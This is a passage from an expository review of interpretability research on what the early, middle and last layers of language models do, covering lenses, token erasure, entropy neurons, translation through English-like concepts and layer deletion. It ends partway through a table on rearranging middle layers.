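If the last token's state comes to represent a whole word, the word's fragments may become harder to read from it. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained linear probes to predict the current token, the three before it, and the next one from a single hidden state. Each layer had a separate probe for each of these five token positions, trained on 428,000 tokens of mixed text.

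Feucht and colleagues tested probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for 5,063 factual prompts. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in predicting both "Star" and "Wars" dropped quickly in the early layers. It did not drop this way at "Star" or at most other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this drop erasure, and they also found it at the last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles.

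Taken literally, the term conflicts with injectivity, but a small example shows how a linear probe can lose information that the state still contains. Suppose a model has only four words, each made of "ba" or "ca" followed by "r" or "ts". At first its state has a separate coordinate for each fragment, and a linear probe can read both. A later layer then replaces them with one number for the whole word:

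| Word | Number | First fragment | Last fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| bar | 1 | ba | r |
| bats | 2 | ba | ts |
| car | 3 | ca | r |
| cats | 4 | ca | ts |

When the input is one number and there are two possible answers, a linear probe is a cutoff. A cutoff between 2 and 3 always gives the right first fragment, but no cutoff always gives the right last fragment, because "r" and "ts" alternate as the number increases. The best cutoff gets the last fragment wrong for one word in four. The number still determines both fragments, and the table gives both for each number.

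Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which makes it easier for a probe to recover the fragments. But there are far more words and names than coordinates, and the probe has to use the same weights for a fragment in every word that contains it. Erasure therefore suggests that the fragments are stored in a new format rather than lost.

Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for the units that a model treats as words. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, their score is

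ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and −2. The term δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at t gives to the correct token at t + i. The sign s is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. A sequence therefore scores highly if its own tokens become unreadable while the text before it stays readable.

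In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences this method found for Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5% were, and the sequences included phrases such as "gold medalists" and pieces of code. With Llama-2-7B, the method also missed about 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. So erasure is clear in averages over many words, but this score detects individual words poorly.

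Both studies support an early stage that prepares the input, but a narrower one than the adapter hypothesis suggests. An adapter would convert every token, whereas the probes showed a sharp change mainly where tokens had to be combined. For example, "Ashamed", a single token in the BERT model that Conti and colleagues examined, stayed recognizable through most of the layers.

### Three bands of layers in Claude

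Word assembly doesn't show where an early stage ends. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for boundaries across the full depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and computed five measures:

- *Similarity between layers.* For each pair of layers, they compared how the lens's token directions are arranged, using a measure called centered kernel alignment.
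- *Next-token accuracy.* This is how often the model's own next token is among the lens's top candidates.
- *Peakedness.* Excess kurtosis measures how far a set of scores departs from a bell curve by having a few extreme values. A readout with a few clear winners has a high value, and one that resembles random noise has a value near zero.
- *Persistence.* This is how much more often the same token tops the readout at nearby positions than it would if the positions were shuffled.
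- *Dimensionality.* This is the share of the hidden state's dimensions needed to account for most of the variation among the lens directions.

In its common linear form, the first measure is

CKA(K, M) = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖M‖)

K and M are tables, one for each layer, of the similarities between every pair of token directions after centering, and ⟨K, M⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Rotating all of a layer's directions together leaves its table unchanged, so a low value means that the tokens' directions have changed relative to one another.

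The five measures changed at similar depths:

| Measure | Up to about 38% | About 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | One block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | A small step up, then a slow rise | A steep rise |
| Peakedness | Near zero | Raised | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
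| Dimensionality | Low | High | Somewhat higher still |

Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", by analogy with the brain. The sensory band processes the input. In the workspace band, readouts contain abstract content that persists across tokens and that many later components can use. In the motor band, the readouts shift toward the next token. The labels are interpretations, and none of the five measures tests what the first band does.

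The five pieces of evidence are not independent, because they all come from the same matrices J_ℓ. In the early layers, the lens directions occupy only a small part of the available space, so the lens can detect only a small part of the hidden state, and its readouts may be poor whatever the rest of the state contains. This could account for much of the low accuracy, flat scores and weak persistence. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that in some models the change is more gradual.

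The depth at which readouts become meaningful also depends on the lens and on what one looks for. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters, using short family stories that end just before a word such as "daughter" or "grandson". In every model, the lens gave family words a very high probability only from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Curth and colleagues take this as support for the view that early layers assemble words and build features.

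This is compatible with the boundary at 38%, because the family words are candidates for the next token, which the model can't choose until it has worked out the relationships, while the Jacobian lens also detects content from earlier steps. But even in Claude, the logit lens became readable later than the Jacobian lens, so where the readable region starts depends at least partly on the lens.

Using only Claude's weights, Gurnee and colleagues also measured how unevenly attention heads respond to the directions that the previous layer's feed-forward neurons write to. This unevenness rose moderately near the 38% boundary and fell back soon after. The rise suggests that something changes there in the model itself, but it doesn't show what the change is.

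### Blending two countries

A more informative test changes the input. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

The input is country B at α = 0 and country A at α = 1. In between, it is a blended vector that matches no token. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the hidden state at the blended position after every layer.

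To see which country the state was closer to, they measured how far it lay along the line between the two pure states:

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

Here h_A and h_B are the states that the pure inputs produce at the same layer and in the same sentence. The share is 0 for country B and 1 for country A, and computing it requires no lens.

In the early layers, the share was roughly proportional to α, so a slightly different blend gave a slightly different state. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. The state then represented mainly one country, although the input still contained both.

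The change happened over a fair number of layers. One measure of its sharpness is the increase in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90%. This width fell steeply between roughly 21% and 42% of depth, and it fell somewhat earlier in the part of the state that lies along the Jacobian lens's directions for the two countries than in the rest.

An average share of 0.5 can mean that every state is halfway between the two countries, or that half the states match one country and half match the other. To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual sentences with the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway through the network, the part of the state along the lens directions had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while the rest of the state still had many values near 0.5. The rest had also split by the middle of the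 workspace band. So at 38%, the state as a whole had not fully settled.

The share ignores any movement away from the line. If h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (4, 0) and the blended state is (1, 3), the share is 0.25, even though the state is only 1 unit along the line from h_B and 3 units away from the line. A blended state can therefore have a share near 1 without closely resembling country A's state.

Even so, this experiment is the best evidence that the 38% boundary isn't just an artifact of the Jacobian lens. Its result also resembles the one with typos, where Llama-2-7B often mapped a misspelled word to the correct one. In both cases, the layers turn an irregular input into a familiar item, as an input adapter might. But a stack of similar layers could do the same if each one pushed the state slightly closer to a familiar pattern. The gradual sharpening fits that explanation too, so the experiment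 doesn't show that early layers do a different kind of work from later ones.

### Do early layers guess frequent tokens?

Some researchers do find meaningful readouts in the first layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues argue that a model starts with a statistical guess, usually a very common token, and refines it as it takes in more context. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

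In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of readouts at the first layer. The same ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. The first layers plausibly predict common tokens because these are the best guess when little context is available. But the logit lens's early readouts consist mostly of rarer tokens.

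Gurnee and colleagues explain the tuned lens's early-layer results differently. In the first third of Claude's layers, the lens's learned matrix was effectively the identity, and when they removed the learned constant, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions at these depths therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every text.

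A made-up example with three tokens shows how a constant could produce the whole pattern. It leaves out normalization, so the contributions to the logits add together.

| | "the" | "of" | "Garland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the hidden state | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Contribution of the constant | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuned lens logit | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The tuned lens ranks "the" first, while the logit lens, which has no constant, ranks "Garland" first. The tuned lens would also rank "the" first for another hidden state with similarly small contributions. Its preference for common words then comes from its training, and the hidden state may not contain any guess.

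Gupta and colleagues give three arguments that the tuned lens doesn't favour common tokens. First, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts and found that the tuned lens's averages at each layer matched those of the model's final output, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But a lens that gave the same distribution for every text could also pass this test, because the single distribution with the lowest average KL divergence is the model's average output.

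Their second argument is that all the translators have the same training objective, so a bias from training should appear at every layer, but common tokens dominate only in early layers. This doesn't follow either, because a translator relies most on its constant where the hidden state gives it the least usable information about the next token. Deeper states provide more of this information, so their readouts depend more on the text.

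The third argument is stronger. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and reduced the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. It was still the second most common top token in early readouts. How much this proves depends on exactly what they reduced, and their description fits two procedures:

- They may have reduced the weight of "the" in every target distribution. A constant guess would then have learned to give it roughly a thousandth of its usual probability, so its survival would suggest that the hidden states do favour it.
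- They may have ignored most of the positions where the model's answer was "the". The remaining positions would still have taught the lens that "the" is a likely candidate almost everywhere.

Either way, they changed the weight of only one token and kept the lens's constant. A more direct test would be to remove the constant from the lenses for Pythia and Llama, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude, and see whether common tokens still dominate. Neither paper reports this test. If these models behave like Claude, removing the constant would leave the logit lens's readouts, in which rare tokens dominate.

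The hidden state has some influence on the lens's top token. A lens that ignored it would give the same top token everywhere, but about 10% of the top tokens in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B were outside the thousand most frequent. But this variation doesn't mean that the model is guessing from corpus statistics.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues that doesn't depend on the lens supports the weaker claim that the early hidden state at the answer position doesn't yet determine what type of answer the model will give. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a multiple-choice question and replaced the hidden state at that position with the state from a sentiment question at the same layer. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D after a replacement in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in a later layer. This result would be the same whether the early state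 contained a guess at a common word or no guess at all.

### Is the first third really unreadable?

The Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers. This could be a property of the model or a failure of the lens.

If it is a fact about the model, the early layers may be computing things that have no name in the vocabulary, such as how a sentence parses. Some indirect support comes from the middle layers. When the team decomposed middle-layer states into more basic features, most of the features didn't align with any small set of tokens, including those for the loop variable in a piece of code and the first digit of a page range in a citation. The early layers may contain mostly features of this kind.

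Alternatively, the early states may contain nameable concepts in a format that the lens can't decode. The lens's average matrix is likely to be a cruder approximation when it covers more layers.

The lens does miss some content. In the blending experiment, an unblended country name began to appear in Claude's readouts after a few layers, well before 38% of depth. The very first states must also identify the country, since they contain little else, but the lens ranked it low there. In Llama-2-7B, Patchscopes recovered whole words from layers 5 to 7, about 16% to 22% of depth. But these examples concern the current word, so they don't show whether early layers contain intermediate steps such as "Mars" in the question about the fourth planet.

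The R-lens provides more relevant evidence. Its early readouts are clearer, which helped it recover more intermediate concepts in most of the open models tested. In those models, at least, the early layers seemed empty partly because of the lens used to read them. Deleting early layers would show whether the model needs them, but not whether they contain concepts that a better lens could decode.

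Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open for Claude. Their comparison of layers can't settle it, because it shows only that the lens's early directions differ from its middle ones, and both explanations predict that difference.

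## What do the last layers do?

Readouts near the output are easy to get but hard to interpret. If the next token already ranks first a few layers before the end, the last layers may have determined it, or they may only have converted a result from earlier layers into scores.

### From "orange" to "edly"

In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Applied at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near it. Intermediate layers also gave words for the mental task, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "focused". In the final layers, the top token was "edly", which completes the word "crookedly".

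In a second version, the model was told to work out 3² − 2, instead of thinking about the fruit, while it copied the same sentence. The readouts at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before switching to the next token. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear sometimes, though much less often than telling the model to think about it. The instruction therefore affects the readouts from the middle layers, but those from the last layers still match the text being copied.

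None of the fruit appeared in the output, but content from the middle layers can become output when the task requires it. When the team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in a late readout and was also the model's answer. Swapping the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

The switch to "edly" shows only when the next token came to dominate this lens's readout, not that the last layers worked it out. Any lens that ends in W_U must show the next token at the very end, and the hidden state may have contained "edly" long before "edly" outranked "orange".

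Still, a model should have little use for "edly" except at the output. The fragment has no meaning of its own, and the model has to produce it only because of how the tokenizer splits "crookedly". The first layers combine such fragments into words, so later layers have to split words up again, and the last layers are a natural place for that.

### Why the lens stops one block short

The Jacobian lens usually stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. Its developers suggest that this block contains less information about meaning and may specialise in calibrating the next-token prediction, which means adjusting the probabilities to match how often the model is right.

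The chain rule shows how one block can affect every readout. If F is the Jacobian of the last block, and we ignore other positions, then

∂h_L/∂h_ℓ = (I + F) · ∂h_{L−1}/∂h_ℓ

The lens for every earlier layer therefore includes F. If the last block responds to many different changes by raising or lowering the same tokens, those tokens will appear in readouts at many depths. Stopping one block early avoids this but misses anything that only the last block contributes.

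The choice only slightly affected how many intermediate concepts the lens recovered, so it is weak evidence about the last block's role. Studies of individual neurons test the calibration idea more directly.

### Neurons that raise or lower groups of tokens

A neuron is one unit in the wide middle part of a feed-forward block. It adds a fixed vector w_out, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying W_U by w_out gives one number per token, which approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit.

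Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, computed these numbers for five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. They found three common patterns:

- A prediction neuron raises a related group of tokens and leaves most others alone. One raises the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a group. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
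- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

From about halfway through the network, prediction neurons became more and more common. At the end, the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. All five copies showed this pattern, as did five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models don't use weight tying, so it can't explain the pattern. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also reports that prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

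Surprisingly, a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with partly independent errors together give a better estimate than any one of them. For example, if prediction neurons put "a year" 3 logits ahead of a single alternative, its probability is 95%. A suppression neuron that subtracts 1 logit lowers this to 88%, so the model still predicts a year but less confidently.

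These labels come from weights, and W_U · w_out ignores both the normalization and any later layers. Ablation (switching a component off) shows whether neurons matter in practice. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablated neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. This changed the predictions, while ablating all the other neurons changed them very little. The shared neurons in the later layers were the most stable during training, but those in the early layers seemed to matter most for the final prediction. So although the last layers contain many neurons with a clear effect on tokens, they aren't necessarily the most important layers for the prediction.

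### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues studied a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that affects how certain the model is. When they forced its activation up, the model became much less certain, but the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Its direct effect varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model, yet it had the 15th-largest weights, which weight decay should have shrunk if the neuron were useless.

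The last layers can change the logits indirectly, through the final normalization. Suppose a model has two tokens, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0), and its normalization rescales every state to length 10. Both tokens have a zero in the third coordinate, so adding to that coordinate of the state has no direct effect on the logits. But it makes the state longer, so the normalization shrinks the first two coordinates, and the logits shrink with them.

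| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| State before normalization | (8, 6, 0) | (8, 6, 24) |
| State after normalization | (8, 6, 0) | (3.1, 2.3, 9.2) |
| Probability of A | 88% | 68% |
| Probability of B | 12% | 32% |

A lens that decoded only this neuron's output, (0, 0, 24), would give A and B the same score, so it would not show an effect that nearly triples the probability of B.

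*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that real models have directions like this third coordinate. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. This partly answers nostalgebraist's doubt that a model would leave any directions idle. W_U maps these directions to almost nothing, but the model uses them to control the size of the hidden state's other components.

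To test the mechanism, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss. They then repeated this while holding the normalization's scale factor fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

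Lower confidence is useful when the model might be wrong. In the toy example, the active neuron increases the loss by about 0.25 if A is correct and reduces it by about 0.98 if B is correct, so it lowers the average loss if B is correct more than about one time in five. Real neurons have the same trade-off. After the fragment "Mes", GPT-2 Small confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy", and an entropy neuron reduced the loss. Across many tokens, this neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented large losses on confident mistakes.

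The largest measured effect comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. The same entropy neuron became more active in the second half. When the team capped its activation at its first-half average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been limiting how much attention heads that detect repeats increase the model's confidence. When the team disabled the main head of this kind, the neuron's activation fell substantially.

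They also identified token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. One in Pythia 410M moves it closer to those frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur in that text. Neurons like this also fit the explanation for leaving out the last block, since they change the scores of the same common tokens in many contexts.

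### Does the model think in English?

Translation is the clearest example of what an output adapter should do, because it changes the form of the model's answer while keeping its meaning. Calibration changes how much probability the model assigns to its answer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which were trained on text that was about 90% English. The prompts asked the models to produce a Chinese, German, French or Russian word by translating a word from another language, repeating a word or filling a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, the team chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could use the logit lens to follow the probabilities of both versions through the layers. They avoided the tuned lens because it would tend to skip the intermediate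 English word.

When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and the last ones to the correct Chinese character. On average, neither language had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. English then rose sharply and declined, and Chinese overtook it, rising steeply over the last five layers. In the repetition task, however, Chinese rose alongside English. English also came first when the target language was Russian, German or French, but many of the words in those languages had no single token of their own, so the vocabulary may partly explain why English appears first.

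For the 80-layer model, the team also measured how closely the hidden state points in the directions that W_U uses. Their measure, token energy, is

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u_t) over tokens t / mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over pairs of tokens

where u_t is the row of W_U for token t. A typical row scores 100%. Together with the readouts, it suggested three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
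|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to uniform | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues call these phases an input space, a concept space and an output space. The last phase begins 88% of the way through the model, close to the 92% boundary in Claude, although the models and lenses differ.

But the logit lens can give an English word even if the model doesn't first write the answer in English and then translate it. Suppose the rows of W_U are (0.8, −0.6) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for the Chinese character, where the first coordinate stands for the concept and the second for the language. A state of (10, 0) contains the concept but no language. Its logits are 8 and 6, so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%, only because the English row has the larger concept coordinate.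 If the last layers add 5 to the state's language coordinate, the Chinese character gets 99%.

Wendler and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation. The low token energy means that most of the state points in directions the logit lens hardly detects, and those directions could hold the context and the target language. They conclude that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, rather than with English words.

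An intervention on Claude shows that its output can depend on directions that the lens decodes as English words, so the English readouts aren't merely a by-product of the lens. Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the readouts from its middle layers included "big", "bigger" and the word "Chinese". Swapping the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The experiment doesn't settle whether these directions represent English words or shared concepts, since words with the same meaning may have similar directions in both languages.

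The same team also gave Claude passages in Spanish, each followed by a question, and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question's tokens. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model doesn't seem to need this direction at those positions to choose its output language, perhaps because later layers can take the language from the passage itself.

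### Teaching an English model another language

Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, tested whether output in a new language depends on the last layers. They trained a 24-layer model on English alone, froze its layers, and adapted it separately to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. For each language, they trained new embeddings and a small network added to every layer. The paper calls these networks adapters, but they are unrelated to the adapter hypothesis.

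With the logit lens, few of the top ten tokens were in the new language from the second layer until the last two layers, where the share rose sharply. Removing the small network from a single layer usually had little effect on perplexity, but in the last two layers it drove perplexity above 100. Removal doesn't depend on a lens, so this result is better evidence than the readouts that the last two layers are essential for output in the new language.

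The other layers contributed too. Removing three neighbouring networks raised perplexity by up to 25 points for Arabic and Hebrew, but by less than 10 for German and French. The frozen layers had also been trained only on English, which may have left most of the conversion to the last layers. In mBERT, which had been trained on 104 languages before it was adapted to new ones, up to 60% of the top tokens in the middle layers were already in the new language.

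### Latin letters before other scripts

Changing a word's script converts only its written form, whereas translation also changes the language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite words in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, its middle-to-upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va". These are pieces of the word in Latin letters, which neither the input nor the output uses. Such pieces also appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse models, for target scripts including Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic.

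The objection about English applies here too, since the logit lens might favour Latin tokens for reasons unrelated to how the model works. The team looked only at the last ten layers and treated the readouts as a sign of what one can decode, not as causal evidence. They then intervened on attention heads, the separate units within an attention block.

For these tests, they wrote the same prompts in native script and in Latin letters. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on one version and replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from its run on the other. With five heads replaced at every new token, the model switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Replacing them only at the first new token worked 36% of the time, and replacing five random heads never worked. From Devanagari to Latin, replacing the five heads worked 77% of the time when done at every new token and 4% when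 done only at the first.

This asymmetry suggests that Latin script is the default and that a few heads override it. When the team switched off the ten most influential heads instead, 20% of the native-script outputs changed to Latin, and no Latin output changed to native script. The other 80% stayed in native script, so other parts of the model can also maintain it. Heads identified on Hindi or Arabic also controlled the script in most of the other languages tested, such as Russian, so they seem to control script in general.

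The five heads are in layers 20 to 30 of a 32-layer model. If they are part of an output adapter, that adapter begins about two-thirds of the way through the network and overlaps with layers that may still be processing content.

### When the last layers favour a wrong answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that the last layers sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which they would not do if they only converted the answer into a token. They asked Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models with at most 9 billion parameters to count letters, such as the "i"s in "distribution". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and most models did little better. Some nearly always answered 1.

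Yet the hidden states contained the count. At the last token of the word, linear probes found it with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on. This held whether or not the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy was lower but still substantial in Qwen2.5-3B, so part of the information was already missing there.

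The team then used the logit lens on questions that the models got wrong. At each point in the network, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9, and the last feed-forward block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block accounted for nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

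Datta and colleagues call this suppression, but a wider gap doesn't require the correct answer to lose any probability. Here is an invented case in which the correct count is 2:

| | "1" | "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| After the last layer | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The gap grows by 30 points while the correct answer becomes more likely. Selecting only wrong answers makes this pattern likely, because the gap must then be positive at the end and the last layers often sharpen a vague distribution. The probes don't rule out this explanation either. They show that a trained classifier can extract the count, which may be possible even if the model had not settled on it.

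Patching gives some independent support. The team ran a prompt with a different word or letter and inserted activations from the original prompt. Inserting the activations of a component that helps the model count should move the output towards the original prompt's correct answer. Patching one head in the last attention block of Qwen2.5-3B moved the output the other way, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts, so at least one late component moves the output away from the correct count. A more decisive test would remove the suspected components and check whether the model then counts correctly.

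Larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern, but the experiment covers only one task, on which these models are especially weak. It doesn't show how often the last layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one in ordinary text.

### Does "output adapter" still fit?

The last layers may also finish calculations. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. With the Jacobian lens, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank at about 71% of depth. The second, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The last step is ambiguous because 49 is also the next token, but patching experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found the same order, so the model seems to compute the three values one after another. GPT-2's late copying of "plasma" may be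 another case of a late layer adding information that the state at that position lacked.

The adapter hypothesis allows for some of this, since it concerns only the main job of the last layers. Changing script or language clearly counts as conversion. Adjusting confidence arguably does too, because the hidden state has to determine how concentrated the output probabilities are. But confidence can also affect what the model writes. When a program samples the next token from these probabilities, the entropy neuron in the toy example makes B appear 32% of the time instead of 12%.

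The last layers also have to do some selection. At the token "ook", the hidden state in the middle layers contained the fruit and the side task, but the output needed to be "edly". Passing everything on equally would produce a useless mixture. "Output adapter" is therefore a reasonable name if adapting includes choosing among candidates and setting their probabilities, but it is misleading if it implies that the answer is final before the last layers begin. Even when the correct count could be decoded from a middle layer of the letter-counting models, the models usually gave a different answer.

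## What happens when layers are removed, reordered, repeated or retrained?

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so one can delete a layer from a trained transformer by leaving out what it adds, which gives h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ. The effect on the output shows how much the model relies on that layer, and one can measure it without a lens. If the adapter hypothesis is right, deleting or reordering the middle layers should harm the output much less than doing the same to the layers at either end.

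### Deleting or swapping single layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this on a larger scale, with GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model and spread its predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

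Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. So a layer that runs one step too early or too late still adds something useful, which suggests that neighbouring layers read and write hidden states in a similar format.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. This fits the finding that later parts of GPT-2 Small rely on the output of the first feed-forward block and hardly need the original embedding. Together these are good evidence for an input adapter, but one only a single layer deep, whereas the early band in Claude takes up 38% of the network. Part of the first layer's importance may come simply from being first. Belrose and colleagues note that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, which are image networks with no token embeddings to convert.

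Deleting one layer at a time can also make a job look unimportant when two layers can each do it alone, because the model keeps working unless both are deleted.

### Four proposed stages

From these results and earlier work, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model's layers go through four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
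| Feature engineering | Build features that represent meaning | Probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens's predictions stay vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear from around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and settle the probabilities | Suppression neurons take over, and feed-forward outputs grow |

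For the second stage, probes were trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At the layers where the probes were most accurate, the logit lens's distribution was still spread over many tokens, so the model seems to identify a word's meaning well before it narrows down its prediction.

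"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to one prediction. To test this, the team trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and better than the model. The comparison with the model is a little unfair, since detecting one suffix is easier than predicting any token. But the advantage of groups over single neurons suggests that the information is spread across neurons.

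The division into stages relies more on lenses than the deletion results do. The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from the logit lens and from multiplying neurons' output weights by W_U, so it can't confirm boundaries found with a lens. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. If the first stage is the input adapter and the last two are the output adapter, the output adapter takes up about half the network.

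### Rearranging the middle

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed many layers at once in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They left the first and last layers of Llama2-7B alone and rearranged a stretch in the middle, gradually extending it to nearly all 32 layers. They tested the model on science exam questions, common-sense questions, maths word problems, working out what a pronoun refers to, and predicting the last word of a passage. They also rearranged the layers of the 24-layer BERT-Large, but fine-tuned it for each task, as is standard, which gave it a chance to adapt.

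Here are their six arrangements, from least to most damaging:

| Rank | Arrangement of the middle layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | All run in parallel on the same input, and the average result goes through them again, three times in total |
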